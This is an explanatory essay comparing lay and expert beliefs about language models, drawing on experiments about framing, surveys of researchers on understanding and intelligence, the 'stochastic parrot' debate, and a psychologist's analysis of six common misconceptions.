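If mistaken beliefs about chatbots cause problems, a short explanation might help. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested this in November 2024 with 470 American adults who had no special knowledge of AI. The researchers randomly assigned participants to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools, and the third presented them as companions.

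Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired.

| Capacities | After the companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

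The companion video raised the ratings for cognitive and emotional capacities, but the machine video didn't measurably lower them. For emotions, this may be because the ratings were already close to the minimum, but the cognitive ratings were well above it. People can evidently learn how a model generates text and still say that it reasons or remembers. People who watched the machine video also felt more positive about language models than people who watched no video.

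In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants, and the companion video had the same effect. This time, participants also answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious model. Half of the model's answers were wrong, and half of its explanations contained contradictions.

All four groups agreed with the model about equally often, between 74% and 77% of the time. Across the groups, people agreed with 85% of the consistent answers and 62% of the self-contradictory ones. The group that had watched the machine video agreed with 87% and 57%, respectively. The video therefore made people somewhat more alert to contradictions, but it did not help them spot answers that were consistent but wrong, such as a plausible date for a stranger's birthday.

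A different experiment found that changing only the language has little effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had Americans read articles about language models or recommendation systems between January and May 2026. Some versions used human terms, such as "think", while others described the same facts in terms of mechanisms. The researchers compared opinions before and after reading for the 815 of 900 participants who passed a reading test. Word choice had no substantial effect on views about who is responsible for harm, whether people could lose control of AI, whether it will replace workers, how well safety tests work, or whether AI is good for society. Opinions did change in another group that read articles about catastrophic risks, so a single reading session could change opinions.

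The findings of the two experiments can both be correct. The companion video made claims about what language models are, whereas Hou and colleagues kept the claims the same and changed the wording. They also asked about opinions on policy and society rather than mental capacities. Neither experiment can show the effects of years of exposure to such language.

### What researchers say in surveys

Researchers who study language models disagree about whether the models understand anything, and the surveys of their views predate the models people use now. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 327 researchers who had recently published work on natural language processing. The survey ran in May and June 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text, with enough data and computing power,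 "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense".

That result is now mainly of historical value. Even for 2022 it is a rough estimate, because the respondents were volunteers and made up only about 5% of the researchers who qualified. Americans were 58% of the respondents, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main association. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what "non-trivial" meant in the statement.

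A later survey, *Defining Knowledge* (2024), asked philosophers and computer scientists whether language models know things. Among philosophers, 11% said that current models did and 54% that they didn't. Among computer scientists, 34% said yes and 31% no. When asked whether such models could know things in theory, 24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists said yes. Much of the doubt therefore concerned the models of the time rather than language models in general.

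*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 303 researchers, most of them at universities, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 29% said that current systems were intelligent. The respondents largely agreed on what intelligence requires. For example, 83% named reasoning as a criterion. A smaller majority, 59%, said that current systems lacked it. Respondents who wanted to build intelligent systems were more likely to consider the existing ones intelligent. The survey doesn't show whether having that goal makes researchers more optimistic or whether optimists are more likely to choose it.

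A related survey asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of the 475 people surveyed thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to lead to AGI. The survey was part of a study by a panel of AI researchers that ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025. The question was about future progress, so someone could give that answer and still believe that language models already understand text.

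None of these surveys covers researchers' views since the proofs of October 2026. The answers about reasoning are especially likely to be out of date, because a model has since proved the Unique Games Conjecture.

Only one of the surveys included the same question for experts and the public. For *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) surveyed 76 people who research or develop AI and 212 members of the public in 2025, asking whether AI can be creative. They recruited people through email lists, social media and industry contacts, and most respondents lived in Europe, so the sample doesn't represent any country. Among the public respondents, 74% strongly rejected the idea, compared with 32% of the practitioners. Loakman and Lin suggest that the two groups may mean different things by "creative". A program can be creative if the word means producing unusual ideas, but not if it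 requires intentions and lived experience.

### The stochastic parrot

The best-known phrase in this debate, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper claims that a language model stitches together pieces of language according to their probabilities, without reference to meaning. Bender and Koller had already argued, in the story of the octopus, that a model can't learn meaning from text alone.

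The paper was mainly about the risks of making language models ever larger. In a talk, Bender (2025) listed its concerns as environmental damage, costs that exclude many researchers, poorly documented data dominated by powerful groups' views, and synthetic text that can mislead people or reinforce oppression. Most of these concerns don't depend on whether the models understand language. A data centre uses the same energy either way, and a false article can mislead readers whether or not the program that wrote it understood it.

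As a description of what models can do, the phrase claims that they only recombine pieces of their training text and that they use language without reference to meaning. Othello-GPT's legal moves on unreachable boards and the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture contradict the first claim. The truth of the second depends on whether one accepts Bender and Koller's definition of meaning.

People on the other side reject that definition. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues that people store their experiences, opinions and knowledge in language, so learning from language is a way of learning about the world. On this view, a language model can in principle master language much as a person does. The paper accepts that an octopus that had only overheard two people's messages would fail outside the topics they discussed, and that a language model can't by itself carry out instructions in the physical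 world. Sutskever goes further in his argument about the detective novel, saying that better prediction requires better understanding.

The disagreement is therefore partly about facts and partly about the meaning of words. According to *Charting the landscape of machine understanding*, researchers in AI and machine learning have not agreed on what it would mean for a machine to understand something. Vafa, who led the studies of taxi routes and orbits, treats this as a question of measurement. He said in Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) that the world models of current language models "are lacking", but that researchers could improve them once they knew how to measure their quality.

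Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued in 2021 that researchers mislead themselves with terms such as "understanding", a criticism that Højer and colleagues cite. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott had called such terms "wishful mnemonics", names for abilities that a program's developers only hope it has. Mitchell has also discussed how metaphors for AI, including the parrot, can influence the way people use and develop it, in a podcast interview described in the blog post *Stochastic Parrots and Politicians* (2026). The experiments with videos and articles support part of this concern. Presenting a model as a companion changed what people believed about it, though merely replacing human terms with technical ones didn't.

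### Four distinctions and six misconceptions

Zhicheng Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University (not the co-author of the creativity survey), thinks both sides of the debate rely on folk theories, which are informal explanations that people use to make sense of a technology and decide what to do with it. Experts can hold folk theories alongside their technical knowledge. Lin argues that phrases such as "stochastic parrot" began as limited arguments and became folk theories when people used them as complete accounts of language models.

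His analysis rests on four distinctions:

- **Pretraining and the finished system.** A chatbot has usually been through further training, and its maker may have added tools.
- **The learned distribution and a particular sample.** One dull answer doesn't show that a model gives every interesting answer a low probability.
- **Three kinds of memory.** If someone tells a chatbot her dog's name, the weights don't change. The name stays in the conversation that the model receives as input, and the product may also save it in a separate file and add it to later prompts.
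- **Competence and agency.** A model can do a task well without having beliefs, desires or feelings.

Lin uses these distinctions to diagnose six misconceptions. Two of them are pairs of opposite mistakes.

| Misconception | What is true | What it confuses |
|---|---|---|
| Models are just autocomplete | Pretraining rewards next-token prediction | Pretraining and the finished system |
| Models give the average of the internet | Pretraining favours common patterns | The distribution and a sample |
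| Models only memorise | They can recite some training texts | Kinds of memory |
| Chatbots remember everything, or nothing, about a user | Weights stay fixed during use, but products can store data | Kinds of memory |
| Post-training is a removable filter on a neutral model | Some products do have separate filters | Changes to the weights and external filters |
| Models think like people, or understand nothing | They can do many tasks without a human-like mind | Competence and agency |

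The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 illustrates the misconception about filters. In the official app, a separate program can interrupt or overwrite answers on sensitive subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The downloadable model comes without that program but still censors answers, because censorship is also in its weights. Independent groups reduced this censorship by training the model further or editing its weights, while largely preserving its other abilities.

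Lin finds folk theories in professional guidance too. Policies from the publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science state that language models "are unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin objects that this treats such thinking as something a system either has or lacks, when reliability varies from task to task. Loakman and Lin's survey gives another example when it explains why some practitioners call AI creative. It describes a model's new text as a rearrangement of sequences from the training data, the account of language models that the Othello experiments contradict.

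Lin says the autocomplete slogan is accurate about the mechanism of current models, which he describes as next-token predictors trained by minimising cross-entropy loss. But he thinks it is a mistake to conclude that this objective limits what the finished system can do.

The conclusion is right, but the description needs two corrections. The pretraining objective doesn't reveal the mechanism, and most current models have also been through reinforcement learning, which has a different objective. Lin mentions this later training in his full account but not in his short description.

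His evidence supports only part of the conclusion. He cites a system that gave the programming model Codex access to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a test where language models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. He says the predictor stayed the same while the system changed, but the test compared the system with several other models, so it can't isolate the effect of the tools. Another of his examples is fairer because it tests GPT-4 with and without documents from a search. The documents improved the model's factual accuracy by 32.6% to 49.0%.

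These examples show that tools can extend what a predictor achieves, but not what a model can do on its own. The networks that learned Othello and chess are better evidence of that. Lin's first distinction also combines further training of the weights with the addition of tools such as a search engine. These are quite different changes, and someone who wants to know why a chatbot has improved needs to distinguish them.

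### Lay and expert accounts compared

Højer and colleagues point out that most surveys of researchers ask about the effects of AI rather than the technology. As a result, there is much less polling on how models work than on whether people welcome them. The table compares lay and expert accounts of four subjects. For entries marked "no survey found", any account given comes from published research and arguments, so it doesn't show how many experts agree.

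| Subject | Common lay account | What most experts accept | What experts dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | A chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database (45% of US adults, 2025) | A model can store a few books almost whole, but only a tiny fraction of its training text (no survey found) | Whether weights that can reproduce a book count as a copy of it (no survey found) |
| New ideas | AI can't be creative (74% of the public strongly agreed in Loakman and Lin's mostly European sample, 2025) | Models can write texts that are not in their training data (no survey found) | Whether AI can be creative (32% of practitioners in the same survey strongly said no), and how good its research ideas are (no survey found) |
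| World representations | No survey found | Some networks form an internal picture of a situation and use it to predict (no survey found) | Whether a model trained only on text could understand language (51% of researchers said yes in 2022), and how coherent the internal pictures of large models are (no survey found) |
| Factual accuracy | Information from chatbots is at least somewhat trustworthy on most topics (63% to 70% of UK adults, 2025), though 51% of US adults know that AI can make things up | Models can state falsehoods fluently, and a search doesn't prevent all of them (no survey found) | How much tests that reward guessing contribute to the problem (no survey found) |
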